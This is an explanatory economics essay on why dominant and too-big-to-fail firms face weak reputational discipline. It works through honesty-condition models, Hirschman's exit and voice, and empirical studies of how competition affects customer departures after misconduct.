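# Weak Reputational Discipline of Dominant and Too-Big-to-Fail Firms

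## How does a bad reputation punish a firm?

Reputational discipline is the restraint on a firm that comes from expecting to lose business, funding or staff if its misconduct becomes known. A court can fine a butcher who sells spoiled meat, and his customers can also switch to another shop. For fraud against customers and investors, economists often estimate that the reputational penalty is much larger than the legal one. Klein and Leffler (1981) recall in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because people trust them with precious metals. Higher earnings that depend on trust give people a good deal to lose by cheating.

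A bad reputation punishes a firm only if the people who learn of its misconduct can withdraw something the firm needs. Dominant firms can escape some of this penalty because their customers may have nowhere else to go. So can firms that are too big to fail, meaning firms whose collapse would do so much damage that people expect governments to prevent it. It is easier to judge how much they escape after seeing how the penalty affects an ordinary firm with competitors.

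### From misconduct to lost business

For a bad reputation to punish a firm, four things have to happen in order. The firm does something wrong, outsiders find out, they attribute it to the correct firm, and the firm's counterparties (customers, suppliers, lenders, employees and anyone else with a deal they could change) act on what they know.

Misconduct often goes undiscovered. De Batz and Kočenda (2023), in *Financial Crime and Punishment*, cite an estimate that US authorities catch and punish only 3.5% of financial misrepresentations. Buyers can also be unable to tell which producer supplied a bad product. Klein and Leffler note that the whole industry then loses future sales, not just the cheat, so each producer has a reason to skimp on quality.

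If the news does reach the right people and stick to the right firm, they can respond in several ways. Customers buy less, or pay less for what they buy. Lenders charge higher rates. The firm may also have to spend more to win each sale. The CFA Institute summarises a study that compared 168 firms accused of fraud in US class actions between 1996 and 2009 with 168 similar firms. Lost sales cost the accused firms $104 million on average, and higher selling and administrative expenses another $138 million. Government fines averaged $1.89 million and class-action settlements $11.72 million. (Every firm in the sample had at least one large customer, so these are firms that a single departure could hurt badly. The averages may not carry over to a firm with ten million small customers.)

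Staff can leave as well. *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026) reports Cornell research finding that employees became more likely to quit after their firm's violations, and quit even faster when the penalties came close together or involved new kinds of violation.

Firms seem to know which of these people can hurt them. In *Hacking corporate reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) found that share prices fell by 1–1.5% around both data breaches and 2,700 other damaging events. Surveys showed weaker brands after the breaches, and customers left at a higher rate after the other events. The firms then directed their spending on repair at particular groups. They raised wages only when a breach had exposed employees' records, and those with major government contracts increased their political contributions more than others did. In the working-paper version, Akey,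 Lewellen and colleagues (2024) also report that the firms' market value stayed lower relative to book value for up to five years.

### The condition for honesty

Whether the prospect of all this keeps a firm honest depends on a comparison between money now and money later. A firm that cares only about profit will stay honest if

g ≤ φδπ/(1−δ)

where

- g is the one-off gain from cheating;
- π is the yearly profit the firm earns while its counterparties trust it;
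- δ is the discount factor, the value today of one dollar of profit a year from now (somewhere between 0 and 1);
- φ is the leaving share, the fraction of the firm's future profit that is lost because counterparties leave after misconduct.

Next year's profit is worth δπ today, the following year's is worth δ²π, and so on. The total is δπ/(1−δ), and cheating costs the firm a fraction φ of it. If a firm earns $100 million a year and δ is 0.9, its future profit is worth $900 million today. If everyone would stop dealing with the firm after it cheated (φ = 1), fraud would be worth committing only if it brought in more than $900 million. If cheating would cost the firm only a tenth of its future profit (φ = 0.1), the threshold would drop to $90 million.

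The formula rests on the idea that the prospect of losing repeat sales can make a firm keep a promise that no court enforces. Klein and Leffler developed this idea for product quality. In their model, every customer hears of the cheating and leaves, so φ is 1. Even then, the threat of losing customers deters cheating only if the firm charges more than the competitive price, because a firm that only covers its costs has no π to lose.

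*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) gives a simple version. A seller can spend e to make a product that works, and buyers pay 1 for it. Skimping saves e, so g = e, and honest trade earns 1 − e each period. With φ = 1, the condition becomes e ≤ δ(1−e)/(1−δ), which simplifies to e ≤ δ. The seller stays honest as long as it gives future earnings enough weight, meaning that its discount factor is at least as large as the cost of making a good product.

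Reputation can deter cheating even if only some buyers leave. Cabral also considers products that sometimes break by accident even when the seller has been careful. A permanent boycott after every breakdown would put honest sellers out of business too, so one alternative is for just enough buyers to stop purchasing to make skimping unprofitable. Rearranging the condition shows that this fraction, φ, must be at least g(1−δ)/(δπ). If the firm with $100 million a year could gain $50 million by cheating, losing 5.6% of its future profit would be enough to deter it. This supports the case for reputation as a check on large and profitable firms, because a large π can make up for a small φ.

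Reputation deters misconduct less than the formula implies, for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that all misconduct is discovered. If outsiders discover only a share p of it, the right-hand side is multiplied by p, and with p at 3.5% the $900 million falls to $31.5 million even if every customer would leave. (This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the 3.5% covers one kind of misconduct in one country, and customers may hear of cases that no authority ever punishes.) Second, the formula treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but a manager who collects a bonus this year and retires the next has a much lower δ than the company does.

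Managers can also miscalculate. The finance professor Jonathan Karpoff thought this had happened at Enron, the American energy trader that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Karpoff told the University of Washington that Enron showed a profit of $880 million for 2000 even after restating its accounts, and half of that would still have meant a profitable core business. But Enron's φ was close to 1, because that core business consisted of deals with buyers and sellers of electricity, who stopped believing that Enron would honor them.

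### How researchers measure the loss

Most firms survive their scandals, which makes the reputational loss harder to see. Researchers usually estimate it from the share price. They use about a year of trading before the news to work out how the firm's shares normally move with the market, and from that the return the shares would have had on the day without the news. The difference between the actual return and this expected return is the abnormal return. Researchers convert it into a loss in the firm's market value, then subtract fines and damages and, if the firm had inflated its accounts, the amount by which the false figures had raised that value. The remainder is the reputational loss.

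Suppose a company worth $10 billion admits to false accounts, and its shares fall 5% on a day when the market alone would have lowered them 1%. The abnormal return is −4%, or a loss of $400 million. If investors expect $50 million in penalties, and the invented profits had added $100 million to the company's market value, the remaining $250 million is the reputational loss.

When a firm's false accounts come to light, part of the fall in its share price corrects for profits that never existed, and would happen even if every customer stayed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, attribute 8.8% of the loss to legal penalties and 66.6% to lost reputation, which leaves about a quarter for this correction.

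An earlier, much-cited study, Karpoff and Lott's *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993), examined 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. According to the University of Washington's summary, when the victims were private parties, firms lost an average of $60.8 million in share value, and fines, restitution and other legal costs explained only 5.5% of the loss. The remaining 94.5% is well above the 66.6% that Karpoff, Lee and Martin attribute to lost reputation. Fraud of this sort may be an extreme case, since Karpoff's 2012 survey of the field, as cited by de Batz and Kočenda, found that financial crimes, especially accounting frauds, draw the strongest market reactions of any corporate misconduct.

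A residual includes everything the researcher failed to subtract. American cases tend to come out in stages over years, starting with a rumour, then an investigation, a settlement and private lawsuits. Part of the fall in share price may therefore come before the date the researcher picked, and investors on that date are still guessing at the fines. Some of the fall may also reflect profit the firm loses by giving up the forbidden practice, whether or not anyone thinks worse of the firm.

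*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studies a setting that avoids most of the timing problem. Between 2001 and early 2011, the UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally made a case public only when it was over, announcing the fine and any compensation together, and private lawsuits hardly ever followed. Of the 341 cases, 83 concerned listed companies, and 40 of those remained after excluding cases with leaks, unspecified compensation or other news on the same days.

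Over three days around the announcement, the shares of these 40 firms fell by 1.68% more than market movements explain. Fines came to 0.15% of firm value and compensation to 0.12%, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41%. Armour and colleagues describe this loss as nearly nine times the fines; it is about five times fines and compensation combined. In the 26 cases where the firm had wronged its customers or investors, the shares fell 2.62% and the reputational loss was 2.31%. Penalties for harm to outsiders produced no significant fall.

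Armour and colleagues also checked whether forgone profits explained the residual. If they did, the residual should have been larger for misconduct that had plainly made money, such as mis-selling, than for misconduct that had not, such as careless handling of customers' data. They found no significant difference, but 26 cases is a small sample for detecting one. The size of the fall also depends on which cases count as clean. When they put back most of the discarded cases, for a total of 80, the fall for wrongs against customers and investors halved to 1.32%.

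One of their secondary results bears directly on dominant firms. Larger firms suffered proportionally smaller reputational losses: on their estimate, a doubling of market value goes with a loss about 0.3 percentage points smaller. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors already know more about large firms, so that a regulator's announcement surprises them less. But the pattern is also what one would expect if large firms' customers are less inclined to leave, and the regression cannot separate the two explanations. (The result is fragile anyway, and loses statistical significance in some versions of the analysis.)

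Journals may prefer large, clear effects, which would make the average published estimate too big. De Batz and Kočenda collected 480 estimates from 111 studies of financial crime. The average abnormal fall in share price was 4.8% over the days studied, and 2.1% after they corrected for selective publication. Both figures include the effect of fines, so they do not isolate the reputational loss. But the correction does suggest that the careful British estimate of 1.68% is closer to the truth than many larger ones.

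A share price reflects what investors expect customers and lenders to do, but it doesn't show whether customers left. Mays Business School's *Understanding the real impact of securities litigation on corporate reputation* (2025) urges researchers to use more direct measures of reputation where they can. The comparison of 168 accused firms with their peers is valuable because it used such a measure, sales, and found that the accused firms' sales had fallen.

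### Why people stay

When a firm defrauds customers or investors, the damage to its reputation usually costs it more than the fine, but the effect may not last. Griffith University's *When scandal doesn't hurt enough*, on corporate scandals in Japan, reports that each successive scandal affects profits less. One possible reason it gives is that customers have few alternatives, in which case they may keep buying from a firm they strongly disapprove of.

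Leaving a supplier, or ceasing to buy from it, is what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. A diner who finds a cockroach in the soup and never comes back has used it. (Complaining to the manager and staying is what Hirschman called voice, which also takes in protests, lawsuits and politics.)

Customers who leave a firm usually face a switching cost, which is the money, time, data or risk involved in changing supplier. Someone who changes banks, for example, has to redirect a salary and a dozen regular payments, and might miss one. Customers are locked in when their switching cost exceeds the benefit of leaving. If a printer accepts only its maker's cartridges, and replacing it would cost $120 but save $40 on ink, the owner will keep it unless they dislike the maker enough to pay the other $80 to leave.

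Customers sometimes stay with a firm because other customers do. A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is useful to someone because their relatives are on it. Anyone who quits in protest loses the family chat and barely hurts the app. The whole family could switch together and lose very little, but someone would have to persuade them all to move at the same time.

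Lenders can have a reason to stay with a firm despite its bad reputation if they see an implicit guarantee, which is the belief that a government would rescue the firm's creditors although no law requires it to. Creditors who believe this about a large bank have little reason to charge it more interest when they read about its misconduct.

These people can know what the firm did, and not have forgiven it, and still stay, which lowers the leaving share, φ. Because φ multiplies everything on the right-hand side of the condition for honesty, the firm with $900 million of future profit and a leaving share of 0.1% has reason to stay honest only when cheating would bring in $900,000 or less. When φ is close to zero, any restraint on the firm must come mostly from something other than its reputation.

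## What changes when customers cannot leave?

Customers who cannot leave can still complain. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines the choice between leaving and complaining, starting with a firm whose quality has slipped for a reason its managers could fix if they knew or cared. They may find out from falling sales (exit) or from complaints (voice). One of Hirschman's examples is a bad school. Parents can move their child or complain to the principal and the school board. Since changing schools may mean moving house, many will complain first.

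Buyers can usually leave a firm (exit) easily and without having to argue, whereas complaining (voice) takes time and effort and may achieve nothing. Hirschman therefore expected people with a good alternative usually to leave and people without one to complain. By that reasoning, a firm whose customers cannot leave should receive constant complaints, which might partly replace the pressure that lost sales put on other firms.

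Customers who cannot leave have more reason to complain, but their complaints carry less weight because managers who know these customers will return anyway can ignore what they say. Hirschman saw both effects but never quite settled which was larger.

### The lazy monopoly

A firm can perform worse when some customers can leave than when none can. Hirschman got this idea from the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though trucks competed with them, including for peanuts travelling hundreds of miles to port. The shippers who minded the delays most, and who would have complained about them, had switched to trucks. The railway lost revenue when they left, but the government covered its deficits, so the managers had little reason to worry.

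A price increase drives away the customers who barely thought the product worth the old price, but a drop in quality may first drive away those who care most about quality and would have paid more to keep it. Hirschman used the term "lazy monopoly" for a firm that finds this convenient. A monopolist bent on profit would want to keep every customer, but a lazy one prefers to avoid effort and may be glad when its most demanding customers find an expensive alternative, because those who remain are less able or less inclined to complain. So a leaving share above zero doesn't prove that customers are disciplining the firm. If the 5% who left wrote most of the complaints, the managers may be more comfortable than before.

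In Hirschman's account, loyalty delays exit. Loyal customers stay longer than the alternatives justify because they hope the firm will improve, which gives them a reason to push for change. Their staying also gives the firm time to recover. Loyalty and lock-in look the same in sales figures, but loyal customers may eventually leave, while locked-in customers want to leave and can't afford to. People with no other supplier still have one form of exit, the boycott, if they can manage without the product for a while, as they can with grapes but not for long with drinking water.

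Exit can also fail when there are many competitors. Hirschman pointed out that if every firm in an industry sells a product with the same defect, disappointed customers move from one firm to the next, and each firm gains about as many as it loses. No firm's sales fall, and customers keep switching instead of complaining. In the honesty condition, each firm's φ is close to zero even though switching is free.

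### Complaints to dominant airlines

In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) try to resolve Hirschman's ambiguity by asking when a firm would bother to answer a complaint. They argue that it depends on how much the firm earns from the customer, and firms with few competitors earn more from each one.

In their model, passengers have an unwritten bargain with their airline. A passenger who has a bad flight complains, the airline offers compensation worth at least the trouble of complaining, and if it offers nothing the passenger switches to another airline for good. Such a bargain can hold if

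C ≤ δm/(1 − δ(1 − s))

where C is what it costs the passenger to complain, m is the airline's margin on each trip before any compensation, s is the chance that a trip goes wrong, and δ is now the discount factor from one trip to the next. Suppose complaining takes $20 worth of trouble, one trip in ten goes wrong, and δ is 0.9. The right-hand side is then about 4.7 times the margin, so the airline will pay $20 to keep the passenger as long as it earns at least $4.22 a trip. With perfect competition the margin shrinks to nothing, no airline pays, and passengers don't waste their time complaining.

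The bargain may also fail under pure monopoly. A passenger with no other airline to choose can threaten to leave, but the monopolist expects them to come "crawling back", as Gans and colleagues put it. Voice should therefore be most useful against a firm that dominates its market but still has a rival or two.

To test this, Gans and colleagues collected nearly 3.9 million tweets to or about the seven largest US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014, and linked about 1.4 million of them to a city. For each airline, city and day, they compared the number of tweets with the number of flights that left more than 15 minutes late or were canceled. Because they compared airlines in the same city on the same day, a snowstorm that delayed all airlines equally would not affect the result.

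People tweeted more when an airline ran late. The effect was modest on average, with a one-standard-deviation rise in delays associated with 0.078 standard deviations more tweets. Compared with cities where the airline ran less than 15% of flights, the effect was about 85% larger where it ran 30–50% and more than twice as large where it ran over half. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021) again find a stronger response for airlines with a large share of flights in the published version, *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*.

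The airlines publicly answered about 21% of the tweets. They were more likely to answer people from cities where they ran over 30% of the flights, and people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme, which fits the idea that they look after the customers who are worth most to them. (They may have answered others by email, which the data would miss.)

This is decent evidence that people complain more to dominant firms. It is much weaker evidence that complaining replaces leaving, because replying on Twitter takes an airline almost no effort, and the study measured tweets and replies, not whether flights became more punctual. The study also doesn't cover true monopoly. Delta dominates Atlanta, but an unhappy customer there can still buy a ticket from another airline, and in the theory, that possibility makes the complaint worth answering.

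### Why a monopolist might stop trying

So far we have assumed that customers know when a firm has let them down. But often they see only a bad result, such as a car that breaks down a week after its service, and can't tell whether the cause was carelessness or bad luck. In *Reputation and Competition*, Hörner (2002) starts from an argument about monopoly by the economist Bengt Holmström and shows that a firm's rivals then matter for another reason.

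Customers don't know whether a firm is capable or inept. If a capable monopolist always makes an effort, its record gradually convinces them that it is capable. After that, they put any bad result down to bad luck and keep paying the same price. The monopolist can then slacken without losing revenue, so it does. But customers can foresee this, so there is no equilibrium in which a capable monopolist always makes an effort and customers believe that it does.

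One more failure matters little once a firm has a good record. Suppose, for example, that a capable firm that makes an effort produces a good result 90% of the time, an inept firm does so 50% of the time, and customers at first think the two kinds of firm equally likely. After 18 good results and 2 bad ones, customers are 99.9% sure that the firm is capable. Another bad result lowers this to 99.7%. Their estimate of the chance of a good result next time falls from 89.97% to 89.87%, so the price they will pay barely changes.

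When a firm has rivals, customers judge it against them, so it can lose customers who still think highly of it. If customers' confidence in a firm drops from 99.9% to 99.7%, they will leave for a rival at 99.9% that charges the same price. In the simplest version of Hörner's model, where all firms charge the same price and capable firms always make an effort, the only firms still in business are those that have never produced a bad result. After a bad result, a firm's customers think slightly less of it than other customers think of theirs, and they all leave because they can switch for free.

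Hörner notes that this ruthless system drives out capable firms that were merely unlucky. Hirschman hoped that exit would help a firm recover from a lapse, but in this version of Hörner's model it doesn't, although the fear of it keeps firms working hard. In other equilibria, customers forgive a failure if the price falls far enough.

The model assumes that switching is free, but even a small switching cost could stop customers from disciplining the firm by leaving. With the numbers above, a customer who switches after the third bad result improves their chance of a good one by about 0.1 percentage points per purchase. With a discount factor of 0.9, that improvement is worth about 1% of the value of one good result, added up over all future purchases. If switching costs more than that, the customer will leave only after a run of failures, and a firm can slack a good deal before that happens.

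Two firms may be enough for discipline as long as customers can move between them. *Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2004) studies a market with two sellers, in which customers tolerate quality down to a certain level and switch to the other seller if it falls lower. In an earlier version, *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2001), the firm with the better reputation charges more, sells more and has a higher stock-market value, but occasionally loses this position to its rival. So a market leader can still be under threat. In these models, a firm is protected from discipline when its customers have no other seller to turn to, and market share is an imperfect measure of that.

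### Why competition can also make honesty unprofitable

Competition lets customers leave a firm, but it also reduces the profit the firm would lose if they left. In Klein and Leffler's model, honest firms have to charge more than their costs. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, asks why a competitor wouldn't undercut them.

Say that a good product costs $10 to make and a shoddy one $6, and δ is 0.9. If a firm's number of customers is steady, and all of them would abandon it for cheating, the lowest price at which honesty pays is

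$10 + (0.1/0.9) × $4 = $10.44.

The 44 cents are the premium for good behaviour. (The premium has to be larger if custom is erratic. A firm that occasionally gets twice its usual number of customers would need 89 cents, because a busy month is the best time to cheat.)

Now suppose one firm drops its price to $10.20 for a month. Kranton points out that customers needn't suspect shoddy goods. Cheating would save the firm $4 per item whether it charges $10.44 or $10.20, and it refrains because it expects profits in later months. The temporary price cut doesn't reduce those profits, and it increases them if the new customers will stay. Customers therefore believe the offer and accept it, and every other firm has the same reason to cut its price. These cuts eliminate the premium, and without it no firm has a reason to keep making the good product.

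This result depends on firms being able to keep the customers they win. If new customers would leave again the next month, a firm that has attracted many of them does better by cheating them. Customers know this, so they ignore the offer and the premium survives. The result also depends on firms not colluding to keep prices up. Kranton suggests that guilds and professional associations may have protected quality partly by restricting competition, which complicates the view of them as cartels.

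Taken by itself, Kranton's argument suggests that a dominant firm should be more honest than a competitive one, since nobody is forcing its prices down. But in this model, every customer leaves a firm that has cheated, even though the model allows for switching costs when a competitor cuts its price. Dominance therefore protects only the firm's profit in the model, whereas in practice it tends to protect the firm from punishment too.

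A similar problem affects the claim that large firms behave better because they have more to lose. Fishman and Rob (2005), in *Is Bigger Better?*, give the best version of it. In their model a firm can spend money to improve its chance of making a good product, and news of its record spreads by word of mouth, from old customers to new ones. A firm starts small. Once it has gone long enough without a bad product, people begin to act on recommendations, and it grows until the next bad product, when it loses all the customers who came by recommendation and has to start again. A firm that has spent twenty years building up its clientele has more to lose from a failure than a beginner has, so it spends more on quality. (The model also has a gloomy equilibrium in which customers expect nothing from any firm, and no firm invests.)

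Fishman and Rob support this with a study of eBay sellers by Cabral and Hortaçsu. It found that a seller's growth slowed sharply after the first negative review and that further negative reviews then arrived about twice as fast. This would be expected if sellers take less care once they have less reputation to protect, but a seller whose service was getting worse for some other reason would produce the same pattern.

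The large firms in this model became large by being good, and they would shrink if they stopped, because their customers can freely look elsewhere. A firm that is large because its customers' files are in a format no other firm can read makes just as much profit, but it risks little of that profit if it gets worse.

### Profit and leaving share together

A dominant firm has more profit to lose, π, but would lose a smaller fraction of it, φ. Suppose a competitive firm earns $10 million a year, a dominant firm earns $30 million, and each could make a one-off gain of $20 million by cheating (g = 20). With δ at 0.9, each firm's future profit is worth nine times its annual profit.

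The competitive firm's future profit is worth $90 million, so it will stay honest if φ is at least 20/90, or about 0.22. The dominant firm has $270 million to lose, so a φ of about 0.07 is enough. If both firms had the same leaving share, the dominant one would be easier to keep honest. But at a φ of 0.05, the competitive firm would lose $4.5 million by cheating and the dominant firm $13.5 million, so both would cheat to gain $20 million.

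The dominant firm earns three times as much as the competitive firm, so it would lose more money by cheating as long as the percentage of future profit it would lose is more than a third of the competitive firm's. If the competitive firm would lose 30% of its future profit, that is $27 million. The dominant firm would lose the same amount at 10%. At 5%, the dominant firm would cheat even though the competitive firm would not.

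This comparison makes the dominant firm look easier to deter than it usually is, because a firm with more customers can usually make more by cheating them. If its gain were also three times as large, at $60 million, deterring it would take the same leaving share as deterring the competitive firm, 0.22, and its extra profit would give it no more reason to be honest.

*Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) models a firm that decides in each period whether to make a good product at some cost or a poor one at no cost, while its rivals always make good ones. If the firm ever cheats by making a poor product, customers expect poor products from it forever and will only pay accordingly. The firm compares the saving from cheating with the difference between its profit with a good reputation and its profit with a bad one. More competitors reduce all three amounts, so the overall effect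 on the firm's incentive to make good products could go either way.

The table below uses illustrative numbers in Bar-Isaac's formulas. A good product has a quality of 1 and costs 0.2 per unit to make, while a poor product has a quality of 0.75. The rivals' products are perfect substitutes apart from their quality, and δ is 0.8. Profits are in thousandths of the model's unit of money, and φ covers profit lost through both lower prices and lower sales.

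| Number of rivals | Profit per period while trusted (π) | Fraction lost after cheating (φ) | One-off gain from cheating (g) | Future profit lost by cheating | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 12% | 45.0 | 38.8 | No |
| 1 | 35.6 | 23% | 31.7 | 33.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 8.9 | 53% | 18.3 | 18.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 6.5 | 61% | 16.4 | 15.9 | No |

The monopolist is the most profitable firm in the table, but it cheats because it would keep 88% of its profit even after ruining its reputation. With one rival, it is honest. With five, it cheats again, because although it would lose most of its profit, that profit is too small to be worth protecting. This pattern depends on the numbers used, and the monopolist would also be honest if δ were 0.9.

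Whether dominant firms face more or less reputational discipline than others depends on how quickly φ falls as a firm becomes more dominant, compared with how quickly its profit and its potential gain from cheating rise. The theory doesn't determine these rates, so they have to be measured, and the answer may differ between airlines and banks.

### When margins matter more than departures

Competition can affect misconduct even if customers never react to it. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, considers someone in a firm who could, for example, sell people insurance they don't need. That person weighs the extra profit against a guilty conscience and the penalty for being caught. The penalty can be a fine or the loss of a well-paid job, and it is larger when the firm's profits are larger.

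When a new competitor takes some customers, all three considerations shrink. There are fewer people to cheat, so cheating brings in less money, but there are also fewer victims to feel bad about and less profit to lose. If prices stayed the same, these effects would cancel out and the amount of misconduct wouldn't change.

But prices do change. In a mass market, where customers see little difference between firms' products, firms cut prices to win people back. Their margins fall, so they have less to lose from being caught, and misconduct rises. In a niche market, firms give up on the customers who were ready to leave and charge the devoted ones more. Their margins rise, so misconduct falls. Thanassoulis gives credit cards as an example of a niche market, because card issuers charge interest far above their cost of funds even though hundreds of banks compete.

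This holds for misconduct that people reason about coolly, which Thanassoulis thinks is likely to include mis-selling. Some misconduct provokes an immediate feeling that it is wrong, and money laundering may be an example. Here the discomfort is more like a fixed cost, and small firms in crowded markets don't make enough from the misconduct to be worth it. A firm in a concentrated market may, although in Thanassoulis's model this happens only if the market is a niche one. (Which kinds of financial misconduct provoke which reaction is a conjecture, as Thanassoulis says.)

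High margins could therefore give a firm with captive customers a reason to behave well even when φ is zero, but only if someone other than its customers, such as a court, a regulator or its directors, would take those margins away for misconduct.

The British and international cases that Thanassoulis cites come from different kinds of market. UK lenders mis-sold payment protection insurance, which cost them tens of billions of pounds, in a market that had 6,619 active firms in 2008. Between 7 and 18 banks submitted the figures for Libor, a benchmark interest rate that some of them manipulated.

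## Do customers punish misconduct less where there are fewer rivals?

*Competition and the Reputational Costs of Litigation* (von Meyerinck, Pursiainen and Schmid, 2025) tests whether accused firms lose a larger share of their customers where there are more rivals. It covers 29 class actions that shareholders filed between March 2018 and February 2020 against companies with shops, restaurants or other outlets, including Papa John's, Costco, CVS and AT&T. The paper uses location data from about a tenth of American mobile phones to count monthly visits to these companies' 25,155 outlets and to 123,129 outlets of other firms in the same ZIP codes and narrowly defined industries.

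In securities suits like these, investors say that a company misled them. Papa John's shareholders, for example, said the pizza chain had failed to disclose sexual harassment and other misconduct by its executives. Such misconduct did not change the product, though customers might well disapprove of it.

In the month of the lawsuit and the five months after it, visits to the accused firms' outlets fell by 3.8% relative to the comparison outlets. Some of the missing customers seem to have gone to rivals. In a version of the analysis with looser controls, the accused outlets lost 4.8% of their visits while the comparison outlets gained 1.8%. (The gap between the two therefore overstates the loss, because a customer who moves next door counts once as a loss and once as a gain.)

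### More rivals, fewer visits

Von Meyerinck and colleagues measured competition mainly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of firms' squared market shares. A firm's market share here is its share of the outlets of its type in a ZIP code. The HHI is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for four chains with equal shares, 0.5 for two, and 1 for a monopolist.

A one-standard-deviation increase in competition reduced visits by about another four percentage points, as much as the average effect. The pattern is similar when competition is measured by the number of rivals. The estimates imply that an outlet with four other brands of its type in the ZIP code would lose about 2% of its visits, one with 14 about 7%, and one with 20 about 11%. Where there was only one competing brand, visits didn't measurably fall.

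The study can't test true monopoly because it compares each accused outlet with a rival in the same ZIP code. The closest evidence is the result for outlets with a single competitor.

The rivals also had to sell much the same thing. Once the analysis included competition within narrow industries, competition among retailers in general made no further difference. Nearby rivals mattered most, although competition across the state had some effect too. So a firm can be one of hundreds of retailers in a city and still have customers who can't buy what it sells anywhere else.

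### Pizza and prescriptions

The study is smaller than its 25,155 outlets make it look, because six companies (AT&T, Sonic, Papa John's, Sprint, CVS and Walgreens) account for about 70% of them. It found 13 to 18 comparison outlets for each outlet of the fast-food chains Sonic and Papa John's, but about one for each outlet of the pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens.

Part of the apparent effect of competition may therefore come from differences in what the firms sell and what they did wrong. People can go without pizza for a month more easily than without their medicine, and harassment by executives is more likely to put them off than an accounting dispute. Von Meyerinck and colleagues describe their result as a comparison between outlets of the same firm, but their regression would also pick up differences between firms.

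It is also unclear how many customers were reacting to misconduct. Several of the companies, including Sonic, Jamba and Tiffany, had agreed to a takeover shortly before the suit. Suits at that stage are usually about what shareholders were told of the deal, which is unlikely to have driven away many customers.

Falling sales might also have led to the lawsuits. Shareholders tend to sue after a share price has fallen, and a restaurant chain's shares often fall because fewer people are eating there. Visits had begun to slip before the suits, though not by a statistically significant amount. Von Meyerinck and colleagues also measured the change in visits from when the alleged deception began, using the 10,980 outlets for which they had early enough data. On this measure, visits fell by 9.7%, and even outlets with one competing brand lost about 4%. They suggest this date may better capture when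 customers reacted. But most customers can't have known about a deception that had only just begun, so some were probably leaving for other reasons.

A chain whose food was getting worse would also lose the most customers where they had the most alternatives. The study is therefore better evidence that rivals help customers leave than that customers left to punish misconduct.

Some evidence suggests that customers were punishing misconduct. Visits fell further when news coverage of the firm became more negative, though the amount of coverage made no difference. They also fell further in counties that were more religious, had more civic life or voted more heavily Republican. Von Meyerinck and colleagues argue that people in these counties are more willing to hold firms to account, whereas worries about quality should be much the same everywhere. These differences are modest, at about 0.4 to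 1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation, and the counties differ from others in many ways besides their attitude to wrongdoing.

### Share prices and revenue

Two larger tests depend less on a few chains. The first covers 3,074 securities suits filed since 1996. From ten trading days before the suit to one day after it, the accused firms' shares fell by an average of 9.8% more than market movements explain. The fall was about one percentage point larger for each standard deviation increase in competition. For firms with no listed competitor in their industry, it was about 5% instead of 10%.

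That last comparison is based on about 100 suits, and a firm with no listed competitor may still have private or foreign competitors. The HHI alone explains about 0.1% of the variation in returns, so the level of competition is of very little use for predicting the return in any particular case.

The second test covers revenue after 3,438 lawsuits. In the year beginning with the quarter of the lawsuit, accused firms' revenue fell by 7–8% relative to other firms in their industry, and by a further 1.5 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of competition. But some of these firms had presumably been inflating their sales figures, so part of the fall may be a correction of those figures.

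The cost to a firm depends on how long the drop in business lasts. Visits to the outlets returned to normal after about six months. If profit moves in line with visits, a 3.8% drop for half a year costs 1.9% of one year's profit. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is about 0.2% of the firm's future profit, or a leaving share (φ) of 0.002. In the larger sample, however, revenue showed no similar recovery, and gross profit fell by about 15%. If a loss of that size were permanent, φ would be 0.15.

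Von Meyerinck and colleagues suggest that firms may have won customers back by cutting prices, which would explain why visits recovered but revenue didn't. Having to cut prices would still be a punishment, but it wouldn't show up in customer counts. φ could still be anywhere in a very wide range, and the data don't follow firms for long enough to narrow it much.

All three tests leave out financial firms, so they can't tell us how bank customers behave. Nor did anyone assign competition to firms at random. Crowded industries differ from concentrated ones in margins, in the age of their firms and in what they sell. (At least competition has only a weak relationship with whether investors sue in the first place.)

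### Do firms with more rivals break fewer rules?

If competition makes firms lose more when they are caught, firms with more rivals should offend less. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?* on 8,427 listed American firms from 2000 to 2018, again leaving out banks, as well as utilities. They counted penalties from federal agencies and the Justice Department.

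The measure of competition comes from the product descriptions that firms must publish in their annual reports. A firm scores highly if its rivals have recently changed their descriptions to be more like its own, which suggests that they are moving into its market. The score measures the threat from rivals, so a firm with a large market share can still score highly.

Firms in the third of the sample facing the least competitive threat had at least one violation in 17% of years, compared with 7.4% for firms in the third facing the most. Average penalties hardly differed between the two groups before any adjustment, at about $161,000 and $151,000. After adjusting for size, profitability, industry and other differences, Chen and colleagues estimate that a one standard deviation increase in competitive threat is associated with 31.5% lower penalties. That percentage is rough, because the calculation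 uses logarithms and 88% of the yearly records show no penalty. Violations were also more common in more concentrated industries, as measured by the HHI.

A further test used 36 large cuts in import tariffs, which exposed American manufacturers to more foreign competition. Over the next three years, penalties at the affected firms fell by about 19% relative to other firms, although the change was statistically clear only from the second year. Chen and colleagues do not claim that competition caused the improvement. Imports can also lower penalties in other ways, for example by shrinking a factory's workforce, which leaves fewer workers who could be injured.

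Injuries are relevant because customers were rarely the victims of the violations. Workplace safety accounted for 39.5% of them, railroad safety for 22.5%, the environment for 15% and consumer protection for 0.9%. Competition might reduce such violations if customers and staff cared enough about them to leave. Chen and colleagues report that violations were associated with much weaker sales growth in competitive markets.

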